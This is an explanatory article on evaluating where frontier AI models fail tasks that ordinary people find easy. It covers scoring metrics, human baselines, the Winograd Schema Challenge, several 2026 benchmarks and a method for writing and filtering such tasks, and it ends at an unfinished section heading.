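# Finding tasks that average people can do but frontier AI models fail

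## What the method is and where it came from

One way to find the limits of an AI model is to look for tasks that an ordinary person does easily but frontier models (the most capable AI models available at the time of the test) get wrong. A recent example is a picture of coffee mugs, some of them steaming, with the question "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is 4. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the public examples from its benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and reports that models from more than one company fail this task.

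A task counts only if an average person can do it, a frontier model fails it, and the right answer is beyond dispute. An "average person" is an adult from the general population with no special training in the task. Until somebody has checked the claims about people and models, the task is only a candidate task.

The last requirement is easy to underrate. In the mug question, the words "in the forefront" specify which mugs the question is about. If a picture also had mugs on a shelf at the back, a question without that phrase would have two defensible answers, and a model's "wrong" answer would show only that the question was ambiguous.

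Many well-known benchmarks take the opposite approach and test knowledge that only specialists have. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, as a response to models passing 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which call for graduate-level knowledge; one sample question is about an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient script (University of Sydney, 2026). A model may fail a question like that because it lacks specialist knowledge, as nearly everybody does, but missing knowledge cannot explain a wrong count of mugs. Anyone can also check the mug count by looking at the picture, while very few people can check a reading of Palmyrene.

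Researchers call the uneven boundary of what models can do the "jagged frontier". Kelly and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) for the phrase. Models that reach gold-medal standard at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, can still fail at tasks people consider routine.

### Scoring models and people

"Fails" needs a definition, because a model given the same question twice may answer it differently. A run is one independent attempt by a model at one task. Three measures build on it. Pass@1 is the share of single runs that are correct, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs are correct. If a model has the same chance p of getting a task right on every run, and the runs are independent, then:

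- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If a model has a p = 0.97 chance of succeeding on each run, its chance of succeeding at least once in four runs (pass@4) is more than 99.999%, while its chance of succeeding on all four (pass^4) is about 88.5%. The model therefore looks perfect on pass@4, even though it fails at least one of the four runs on roughly one task in nine.

An average over many tasks doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally on all of them or consistently on a few. Suppose one model solves each of 100 tasks 97% of the time, while another always solves 97 of them and never solves the other three. Both have a pass@1 of 97%, but only the second also has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 97%. A single screenshot of a wrong answer could come from either model.

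A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its task, manages its memory and provides tools. A model that can crop and enlarge a picture is taking a somewhat different test from one that sees the picture once. Kelly and colleagues use only single questions with single answers so that the results reflect the model and not the tools around it.

The corresponding measure for people is the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group on the same tasks under stated conditions. Both the group and the conditions matter, and a claim that humans can do a task often means only that some humans can. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that his organisation had tested 400 people on the second version and that the average person scored 66%. In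 the launch statement for the same test, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025), Kamradt said that every task had been solved by at least two people. Both statements can be true, but only the 66% describes the average person, who failed about a third of the test.

### Moravec's paradox and CAPTCHAs

The observation behind the method is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over an immense span of time, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older skills are therefore highly developed and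 run below awareness, so they feel effortless. If he is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan does not accept the paradox as a law. He reads it as a statement about which problems AI researchers find worth working on, with no power to predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI. His objection has some merit, because tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, don't make striking examples, so the famous cases are a biased sample. The paradox is still a reasonable hint about where to look first for failures, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be any.

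Websites put the same gap to practical use with the CAPTCHA, a short test that visitors must pass to show they are not programs. Early versions usually showed a line of distorted letters. The test had to meet all three demands: people had to be able to read the letters, or the site would lose visitors; programs had to fail, or the test would be useless; and the answer had to be certain, which it was because the site's own software had drawn the letters. Image-recognition programs later learned to read distorted letters, and websites changed their tests. Researchers had once listed computer vision among the problems that only a generally intelligent machine would solve, but nobody took the programs' success as a sign that general intelligence had arrived.

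### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The most instructive precedent comes from language. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history, and they tell it partly against themselves, since Ernest Davis wrote most of the sentences. The best-known pair begins with this one:

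> The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.

The task is to say what "it" refers to, which here is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis.

The design prevents programs from scoring well with simple shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearest noun, or always the subject of the sentence, gives the same answer to both versions and so gets exactly one right. Because the test draws one sentence from each pair at random, such a program averages 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs in which the nouns alone reveal the answer, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. He also excluded schemas that could be solved by knowing which words often appear together,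 such as "racecar" and "fast". The remaining schemas seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that an object fails to fit in a container if the object is too big or the container too small. People get about 95% of the schemas right, mostly without noticing that they had to work anything out.

AI systems did poorly on the test for some years. Six entered the only competition, in 2016, which used a related set of sixty pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most entrants had written the facts needed for the published examples into their systems, which did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original schemas to 2018, at 57.1%. Scores then rose quickly, with Kocijan's group reaching 72.5% in May 2019 and Sakaguchi and colleagues reaching 90.1% that November.

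These systems were language models, which learn statistical patterns by predicting words in very large collections of text. Nobody had specifically taught them about suitcases. Their builders then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on pronoun problems of the same form as the test. Sakaguchi's group used crowd workers to write about 44,000 such problems, whereas Davis had written about three schemas an hour by hand.

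The models may have succeeded partly because of a flaw in the test, rather than through common sense. Kocijan and colleagues recount that Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 schemas in the standard set. In one of them, a tree falls through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Text mentions repairs with roofs more often than with trees, so the association alone gives the answer. This flaw is too small to explain the models' success, because a program that solved all 37 and guessed at the others would score about 57%.

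Elazar and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, in which lenient scoring, leftover cues in the sentences and knowledge that leaked in from the huge training texts all contributed. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. They analyzed only systems trained for the task, so their work doesn't establish whether the explanation holds for later models that learned from general text alone.

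Several people had predicted this outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and make no progress on the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system. Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing the challenge would be enough to convince them that a program was intelligent.

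Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the Winograd Schema Challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers had intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They say the designers wrongly assumed that because people seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to do so as well. The schemas also covered less ground than the designers had hoped, with almost nothing on what one person believes about another's beliefs. Each question offered a choice between two answers, which made the test attractive because a computer could mark it, but also made it possible to do well without showing any reasoning. Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their choices, but the designers left that out because they had no clear way to grade an explanation.

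The paper also holds that there was little evidence of consistent common sense in the language models of 2022. The warning about the inference does not depend on this judgement, because a machine can pass a test in a way the test's designers never thought of, whatever its other abilities.

### Chollet's criterion

A model can pass a fixed test without settling what the test's designers wanted to know. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed a criterion for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does not rest on any fixed test. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that AGI will be here when the exercise of creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". He proposed this in December 2024, after a model did very well on his own puzzles. He said that passing them did not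 amount to AGI and that the model still failed some very easy tasks.

Kamradt told Scientific American that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot, and not before. His wording is looser than Chollet's. Chollet's tasks have to be easy for regular people, whereas a problem "that humans can do" might be one that only a few gifted people can do. On Kamradt's wording, people could keep finding such problems long after AI could do all everyday tasks.

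One sound task shows that the criterion has not yet been met. But repeated failure to make such a task doesn't prove that it's impossible, because the next person to try may think of something new.

### Three uses of a found failure

People use these failures to warn users, to diagnose a model, and to argue about general capability. General capability means how well a model does across the whole range of tasks, including ones outside its training. Evidence that is good enough for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

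A warning about a model's failures has to say how often they happen, but their cause can be investigated later. Someone who plans to let a model count stock from photographs wants to know how often it miscounts in the product they will use, with that product's harness and settings. Kelly and colleagues argue that language models can be used for critical tasks, and for many automated ones, only if people have high confidence that they will succeed every time, which makes pass^k the relevant measure. It matters here that the task is easy for people mainly because nobody thinks to check the answer.

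Diagnosing a failure means finding its cause. A model may miscount the mugs that are not steaming because it does not detect faint steam, loses track of the objects, or overlooks the word "not". A developer can tell these causes apart by asking it to count the mugs that are steaming, or by asking the original question about a picture with only two mugs. A human baseline adds little to diagnosis, since a weakness may be worth fixing whether or not people share it.

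Arguments about general capability need the most support: a baseline from ordinary people, a fair test of the model, an answer that nobody can reasonably contest, and a reason to think the task represents a wider ability. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge planned to treat a pass as evidence of common sense, but they lacked a good enough reason to do so. Inferring a general deficit from a failure needs just as good a reason, because a model that miscounts mugs may only have a narrow problem with pictures. Even if AGI means matching humans at most tasks, people can still dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out.

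## Where frontier models still fail at easy things

The best way to write a task like the mug question is to start with a picture. On Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark that includes that question, the five best models answer correctly in 96% to 98% of single runs, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Text-only questions produced many of the well-known failures of 2023 and 2024, but the newest models seldom fail them.

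A study from experimental economics shows in more detail which weaknesses models have overcome. Economists measure how hard people work by paying them to do small, dull jobs called real-effort tasks. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether participants could now hand these jobs to a language model. It gave eight standard tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from cheap ones to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model received every task as a picture with written instructions and attempted it 20 times, and only an exact answer counted.

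| Task | What the model had to do | Average of 23 models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Number pairs | Find the two numbers in a 4 × 4 grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% | 100% |
| Letter decoding | Turn seven digits into letters with a key | 94.1% | 100% |
| Sequence completion | Give the next number in a pattern | 90.0% | 100% |
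| Distorted text | Copy 12 distorted letters and digits | 77.4% | 100% |
| String entry | Copy nine symbols and spaces exactly | 37.0% | 75% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a table of 150 zeros and ones | 27.2% | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Sudoku | Fill in a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% | 85% (GPT-5.2) |

Belotti and colleagues name the best model only for the bottom three tasks. They also calculate that a participant who picked the best model for each task would average 93.1%. That average is possible only if, on each of the other five tasks, some model got every run right, so the figure for each of those tasks is 100%.

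Economists have traditionally regarded addition as more demanding than counting zeros, but counting zeros is harder for the models. The low averages exaggerate the weakness of frontier models, because many of the 23 models were small or old. A model also had only 120 seconds and 2,048 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for its reasoning and answer together, and going over the limit counted as a wrong answer. A model that works through 150 cells one at a time in writing may run out of time or tokens before it answers.

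The study compares what the models cost with what people earn, but it doesn't compare their accuracy. Counting 150 cells takes no special skill, but people paid to do it will make mistakes too.

### Fine detail and counting in pictures

In another of Kelly's examples, the model is given a picture of a neon sign with letters in different colours and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). As with the mug question, the model can fail in more than one way. It might misread the sign, pick the wrong letter or mistake a colour.

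One explanation is that the models perceive images poorly. Software cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. If this step blurs a detail, the model has little information about it to reason from. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps far less on visual tasks than on text and symbols, which fits this explanation.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists counting as a basic weakness that persists even in reasoning models. It cites work that traces this weakness to how models split up their input, how they represent position, and what their training data contains.

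Belotti and colleagues favour the counting explanation for the table of zeros, but their result doesn't rule out misreading, because the models received the table as an image. A reader who identifies each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would read all 150 cells correctly in only 22% of attempts (0.99^150 ≈ 0.22). Two opposite errors can cancel out, so the share of correct counts would be somewhat higher, and close to the 27.2% average even with no weakness in counting.

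*Lost in the Grid* (2026) uses a design that separates the two explanations better. It gives models the same boards once as a picture and once as text. The boards come from mazes and from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The difference between the scores is the visual cost:

visual cost = accuracy with text − accuracy with image

A model that scores high on the text version but much lower on the image version can apply the rules but misreads the board. A model that also does badly on the text version would still fail if it read the image perfectly. The comparison is imperfect because a grid typed out as text has its own difficulties, such as the square directly above another being a whole row of characters away. It is still the best quick check a task writer has. If a model miscounts the zeros in a picture of a table, the writer can type the table out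 and ask again.

### Spatial relations

*TuringSpace* (2026) presents CAPTCHAs about spatial relations, which a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. Its scores from November 2026 are the newest in this area, and they show that current frontier models still fail some of these CAPTCHAs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts (26%) and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153 (41%).

*TuringSpace* also sorts the failures by cause. Misreading the picture accounted for 57.1% of them. The most common single error, misjudging depth, was the deciding error in 152 failures, compared with 39 for the most common reasoning error. Only 7.4% of failures involved operating the screen, mostly because a model acted too early and missed something it should have watched. The models' clicks and drags always landed where intended.

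Misreading caused 35 of the 63 failures on tasks that call for mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object, even though these tasks look like tests of reasoning. It remained a problem when the model could see the effect of each move and correct itself, causing 48 of 63 failures on those tasks. Poor perception also explains most of the difference between the two models, accounting for 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures.

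Sorting failures by cause afterwards gives weaker evidence than an experiment. A model that puts a block in the wrong place may have misjudged its depth, or may have perceived it correctly and then rotated it the wrong way, and whoever sorts the failures has to choose between these explanations. Showing the same scene with stronger depth cues, such as shadows, would directly test whether depth was the problem. The failure counts also don't measure how well people would do, and some spatial puzzles are much harder for people than others.

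### Letters and exact strings

For a time, the best-known example was counting the r's in "strawberry". In 2024, leading chatbots often answered two instead of three.

The usual explanation is tokenisation. Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. "Strawberry" might become three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". Nothing in the number for "berry" shows that it contains two r's, so the model has to have learned that from its training text.

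The letters are certainly missing from the input. It is less clear how much this explains, because Song and colleagues also cite studies that attribute the failure to how the model represents position or to its training data. One test is to put spaces between the word's letters so that each gets its own token. If the model then counts correctly, tokenisation was probably the obstacle, but if it still answers two, the problem is in the counting.

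Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is no longer a useful test. A model that reasons before it answers can spell out the word and count the letters one by one. The answer is also all over the web, so a correct reply may show only that it was in the model's training data.

Copying an exact string has remained hard for longer. In the string-entry task, the model gets a picture of nine characters, which can be slashes, backslashes, brackets, underscores, "less than" signs and spaces, and has to type them back. Belotti and colleagues report that models tend to alter or reformat such characters without indicating it, and produce answers that are nearly right. Tokenisation can't have merged the characters in the input, because the input is an image. It may still cause errors in the output, since a single token can stand for several symbols or spaces, but the study doesn't separate these errors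 from misreading the image.

### Strict constraints

String entry also belongs to a wider class of tasks in which an answer must meet many exact conditions and is wrong if it misses any of them. If a model copies each character correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right only 39% of the time (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39), which is close to the study's average of 37%. A model can therefore score low on whole strings even if it copies most characters correctly.

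In the 6 × 6 Sudoku, every row, column and 2 × 3 box must contain each digit once, and the model has to list all the missing numbers in order. Belotti and colleagues attribute the 25% average to the need to reason about rows, columns and boxes at the same time, and add that the models may have misread the grid. The token limit may also have contributed, though GPT-5.2 scored 85% despite it.

Adding conditions is an easy way to make a model fail, but it also makes people fail more often, because their errors compound too. A person who copies each symbol correctly 98% of the time gets the whole nine-character string right only 83% of the time.

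### Familiar answers to altered questions

In an old riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume that a surgeon must be a man. If someone rewrites the riddle to state plainly that the surgeon is the boy's father, the answer is in the question, but a model that has seen the original many times may still reply "his mother".

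Song and colleagues class this sort of error as weak inhibitory control, meaning a poor ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another. Some of the work they cite attributes the error to the way language models learn. Training to predict the next token rewards a model for continuing familiar patterns, and an altered riddle looks almost exactly like a familiar one.

The habit can also come from ordinary life. If somebody asks whether to walk or drive to a place just down the road, walking is usually good advice, but not if the place is a car wash, because the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) turns this idea into 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a tempting wrong answer. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and its owner asks whether to walk or sail. In another, the internet connection is down, and the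 user asks whether to search online for help or phone the provider.

Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80.3% when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with extra reasoning, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The hardest categories, at 40% on average, were the one with the boat and one about vantage points, in which the observer can't see the target from where they are. Models did best on questions about exponential growth, at 95%.

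Tang calls 40% "near chance", but GPT-4o got every answer wrong in the boat category. Choosing at random between walking and sailing would get about half of them right, so GPT-4o was biased towards the wrong answer. This supports the explanation from habit. The benchmark lacks a control, such as a matching question about posting a letter across the street, where the habitual answer is correct.

Tang says that each model answered each question ten times, but the best model's total is 241 right out of 300, which is three answers per question. The category scores also move in steps of one fifteenth, as they would with five questions and three answers each. Having so few answers makes the finer claims less certain. Tang reports that extra reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 percentage points on questions that depend on the scope of a word, and takes this as a sign of "overthinking".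 But with fifteen answers in the category, the drop amounts to three answers.

Tang set out to write questions that an average adult would get right within seconds, but acknowledges that the benchmark has no formal human baseline, so whether people find the questions easy is untested. Some categories give reason for doubt. One consists of "folk-physics misconceptions", which are mistakes that people make. Another tests intuitions about growth, where the classic puzzle has lily pads doubling every day until they cover a lake and asks when they covered half of it. Many people get that puzzle wrong, and the models may well do better than the average person on this category. All eight models got the same three of the 100 questions wrong every time. The models may share a blind spot, or the questions may be faulty, and only a test on people would help to tell which.

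BrainBench is still a good source of ideas, but its scores are already old. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o, and both companies have since released newer models. A question that models failed in early 2026 needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

### Long lists that demand steady attention

In the Stroop test, which psychologists have used since the 1930s, people see colour words printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. If "BLUE" is printed in red, they should say "red". This takes effort because people read automatically, but they stay accurate even on long lists.

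Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the journal PNAS Nexus published their study in 2026. The journal's press release, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, gives these results for lists in which no word matched its ink:

| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | stable up to 20 words |
| 10 | 57% | |
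| 40 | 15% | 24% |

On lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched words fell to nearly zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower figures for lists of mismatched words, including 1% for GPT-4o at both 20 and 40 words. These figures may come from the mixed lists, but neither account explains the difference.

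The Stroop failure differs from the one in string entry, where a small constant error rate is enough to spoil a long answer. The Stroop scores appear to count single words (the press release describes seven correct colours out of ten as 70%), so a constant error rate would have kept GPT-4o at 91% at any list length, but its accuracy on each word fell as the list grew.

As a control, the researchers also replaced the words with strings of X's in coloured ink. Patel told Dolan that accuracy was then nearly perfect, so the models could evidently see the colours and keep their place in the list. They failed when there was a word to read, and they did so by going back to reading. This is much better evidence than BrainBench provides that models fall back on habit.

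Patel and his colleagues go further and blame the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which weights each part of the input by its relevance to the next step. They argue that attention can weaken the habit of reading but can't shut it off, whereas a person's executive control can keep the instruction "name the ink" in force throughout. Gong and Zhang had already suspected the same mechanism in 2024, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They studied the N-back task, which involves saying whether the current item matches the one N steps earlier. Models did worse as N increased, so Gong and Zhang trained transformers on the task to look for the cause. Song and colleagues summarise the explanation from this line of work as attention spreading too thinly when a task becomes complex.

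The Stroop results are consistent with such an account but don't establish it. The experiment varied the lists but not the network's design, so it can't show that another design would do better or that training couldn't solve the problem. Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and he expects more training data to let models handle longer lists.

It is uncertain how often newer models still fail the Stroop test. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* reports some controversy over the use of outdated models, and one of the study's screenshots dates from January 2025. PNAS Nexus reports "similar results" for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but gives no figures for each model, and newer frontier models have since come out. Patel says that models tend to solve the test perfectly when they run code. He regards this as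 avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision to avoid reading the words. That is a fair complaint for a psychologist, but a user who wants the ink colours still gets them, so a task writer who reports a Stroop failure should say whether the harness allowed the model to run code.

### Social sense and games

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with short stories. In a typical one, Anna puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Ben moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Anna will look when she comes back. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled with tests of this type, while GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini solved many of the standard ones. The standard story has therefore mostly stopped working as a test, but the later models still made mistakes when the wording changed slightly, and they did worse than people in longer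 conversations.

Frontier models have more room to improve on video. *AIRIS* (2026) tests whether models understand social cues in first-person video. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.656 overall, with 0.906 on questions about attention, 0.501 on questions about people's intentions and 0.489 on questions about how to react. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall score among the leading commercial models, 0.726. However, intentions are harder to judge than where someone is looking, and people may disagree about them too. Scores near 0.5 therefore don't show that models do worse than ordinary people until a group of them has answered the same questions.

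Text games test memory and planning as well as social skills. *LLM-Quest Benchmark* uses text adventures from the Space Rangers computer games, in which the player reads a situation and picks from a list of actions. In the first trial, in March 2025, five models played two quests once each. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, finished both, but with so few runs that could easily be luck. The project has since grown to six models, more than 15 quests and over 360 runs.

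The quests are a poor guide to what people find easy. Some need little more than careful reading and sensible choices, but others contain sliding puzzles, scarce resources or dead ends, and many people would fail those too. The final result also doesn't show whether a losing model misjudged a character, forgot an earlier page or planned badly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provides a better human comparison in its benchmark on another game, Earthborne Rangers. The benchmark shows the scores of the average and best human participants beside the models' scores, out of 21 objectives. It also shows which models play worse than their general capability would predict.

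*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models in simple two-dimensional mazes, and 45 of 50 went unsolved. The paper compares two mechanisms, a switch and a gate, each of which takes a single action from a single square. A player can tell how the gate works from the picture and prior knowledge, but has to try the switch to find out what it does. The models did better with the gate, and in 38 episodes they reached the switch's square but didn't use the switch. This suggests that they have difficulty learning by trying things. Poor visual perception may still account for part of the problem, as the paper acknowledges, and a text version of the mazes would help settle this.

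### Kinds of failure that are harder to turn into tasks

The survey by Song and colleagues is broader, but most of what it adds is hard to turn into tasks that an average person can do. Much of its evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and o1, so it is more useful for suggesting where models might fail than for estimating how common those failures are now.

One example is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned from its training text that A is B may be unable to answer when asked what B is. The proposed cause is that these models learn to predict text in only one direction. This has some support, because BERT, an older model that uses the words on both sides, doesn't have the problem. But to catch a frontier model, a task writer would need a fact that the model's training text states in only one direction. Such facts tend to be obscure, so the average person won't know them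 either.

Models also fail to combine facts that they can handle separately, particularly when irrelevant material surrounds them. A writer can use this weakness in a task that needs no prior knowledge by including both facts in the question. Long multiplication, another weakness in the survey, is unsuitable because people are bad at it without paper. Questions of moral judgement are also unsuitable because few have an indisputable answer, although models do contradict themselves on them when the wording changes.

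Physical action is the largest remaining category. People pour water, fold shirts and find their keys without thinking about it, and the survey treats real-world action separately from text and pictures. A task writer with only a chat window can ask a model about these tasks but can't ask it to do them.

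## Writing candidate tasks and keeping those that models fail

To test a known weakness in models, such as misjudging depth or miscounting objects, a writer has to turn it into a question with one right answer, try the question on models, and decide whether to keep it. A writer who settles on the answer only after reading the models' replies can easily mistake a correct reply for a failure.

### From a suspicion to a task

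The writer first states the suspected weakness in a sentence, together with the wrong answer it should produce. For example, the writer may suspect that models report what a familiar object usually looks like instead of what is in the picture. To test this, the writer could show a drawing of a traffic light with four lamps and ask, "How many lamps does this traffic light have?" A model with the weakness should answer three. A model that answers five has also failed, but probably for another reason.

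The task should need only one skill. Asking for the colour of the second lamp from the bottom would add colour and position, and a mistake in any of the three could then cause a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues had this problem in a pilot for Humanity's First Exam. They started from failures that people had shared on X and Reddit, which covered five broad areas, and then drew 500 trial questions from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Questions often mixed several skills, so the team replaced the five areas with 23 narrower abilities and required each new task to test only one.

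A writer also needs more than one task to test a suspicion about what models fail. In BrainBench, the set of 100 trick questions, Tang found ten that all eight models answered correctly every time. The category on self-defeating actions contains some questions that every model solved and others that every model failed, so a writer who had tried only one could have concluded either that models can handle this type of question or that they can't.

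Before any model sees the task, the writer fixes the answer and the grading rule. For the traffic light, "4", "four" and a sentence whose final answer is four all count as correct, but "three or four" doesn't. The question must also state everything the rule requires. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) describe a task that breaks this requirement. It comes from SkillsBench, a benchmark for AI agents that write and run code. The task is to find an earthquake and give a distance, and the grader accepts only answers within 10 metres of its own, 3,878 km. That figure depends on a particular map projection (a way of flattening the globe), which the question never mentions. Measuring in two other ways leads to the same earthquake but gives 3,553 km and 4,153 km, which both score zero.

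The writer then runs the task several times on each of several models, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. For each run, the writer should record the full reply, the model's exact version, the date, the reasoning setting and the harness. The writer should also decide beforehand on the rule for keeping a task, for example that at least one model fails at least three of its four runs.

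Discarded tasks go into a log with their results and the reason for dropping them. If someone tries 200 tasks and publishes only the 10 that models failed, a reader can't tell that the models solved the other 190. Some collections publish at least part of this information. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) presents QuestBench, 256 questions that students wrote in law, literature and other subjects, and reports the spread of difficulty. The four main models all failed the same 128 questions, while 12 others had a pass rate above 50%. The questions draw on the standards of an academic discipline, though, so they aren't tasks for the average person.

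### Blind-Spots-Bench

The questions in Blind-Spots-Bench came from students in a graduate course on reasoning in AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In October 2025, each student had to propose five questions that people find easy and frontier models fail. The benchmark's developers refined the resulting set of about 287 questions and filtered it down to 235. Based on the published percentages, 108 of these are text only, 43 include a picture and ask for a written answer, and 84 ask the model to draw something.

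Many of the questions are simple, as the method requires. One asks for a sentence that ends with the letter "m", and another asks the model to repeat "12341234" exactly 31 times. A third describes a drawer of red, white and green socks in a dark room where the light is then turned on, and asks how many socks one has to take out to be sure of a matching pair. Two are enough because the colors are visible, whereas the familiar version of the puzzle, in which the room stays dark, requires four.

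For each question, the developers wrote a reference solution with the right answer, the conditions a reply must meet, and typical mistakes. One question shows a network of one-way connections, each with a length, and asks for the shortest path from A to B. The reference solution gives a path of length 17, but any path that follows the arrows and has the minimum length counts as correct, even if it differs from the developers' path. The solution also lists common errors, such as following an arrow backwards or inventing a connection.

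A language model grades each reply as correct or incorrect. It receives the question, the reply and the reference solution, and can run code to check details. It must mark a reply incorrect if the reply doesn't clearly state a final answer. The developers found that its grades matched human grades on 96.6% of 88 written answers and 90.9% of 66 drawn pictures. They also found that it did not accept wrong answers from Google's models more often than wrong answers from other models.

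The written-answer scores below are averages over four runs per question.

| Model | Released | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 78.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.0% | 58.7% |

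The developers tested no Anthropic models, and companies have released stronger models since. Counting objects in pictures was among the weakest categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly in 57% of runs on 21 counting questions. Each model attempted the drawing questions once, and the best score was 54.8%.

Models that do well on a widely used index of general capability also tend to do well on Blind-Spots-Bench. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, score up to about 10 percentage points lower than closed models with similar index scores. The developers suggest that some models may be tuned to popular benchmarks. The students were probably trying to defeat closed models when they chose their questions. If so, the selection put closed models at a disadvantage, and the gap could be wider on an unselected set of questions.

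Letting models run code had mixed effects. When models could use Python up to five times per text question, eight of eleven improved, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 9.0 points, but GPT-5.4 lost 5.3 points. The developers found that even on tasks where code should help, such as counting letters and repeating strings, models often wrote correct code but gave it the wrong input, for instance by miscopying the string. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, since there were only 108 questions.

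The developers acknowledge that they have no human baseline, and some of their published examples are plainly too hard for an average person. One is to find three non-zero integers a, b and c that satisfy exp(9 log(a)) − exp(18 log(c)/2) + (b³)³ = 0. Seeing that this has no solution takes some algebra, to simplify it to a⁹ + b⁹ = c⁹, and knowledge of Fermat's Last Theorem. Another is to find the smallest non-negative number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. People who know the puzzle will think of 1729, but the question allows negative integers, so 0 works (1³ + (−1)³ = 2³ + (−2)³). Both are good traps for a model, but a wrong answer to either is not a failure at something that ordinary people find easy.

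### Why an older model solved most of the text questions

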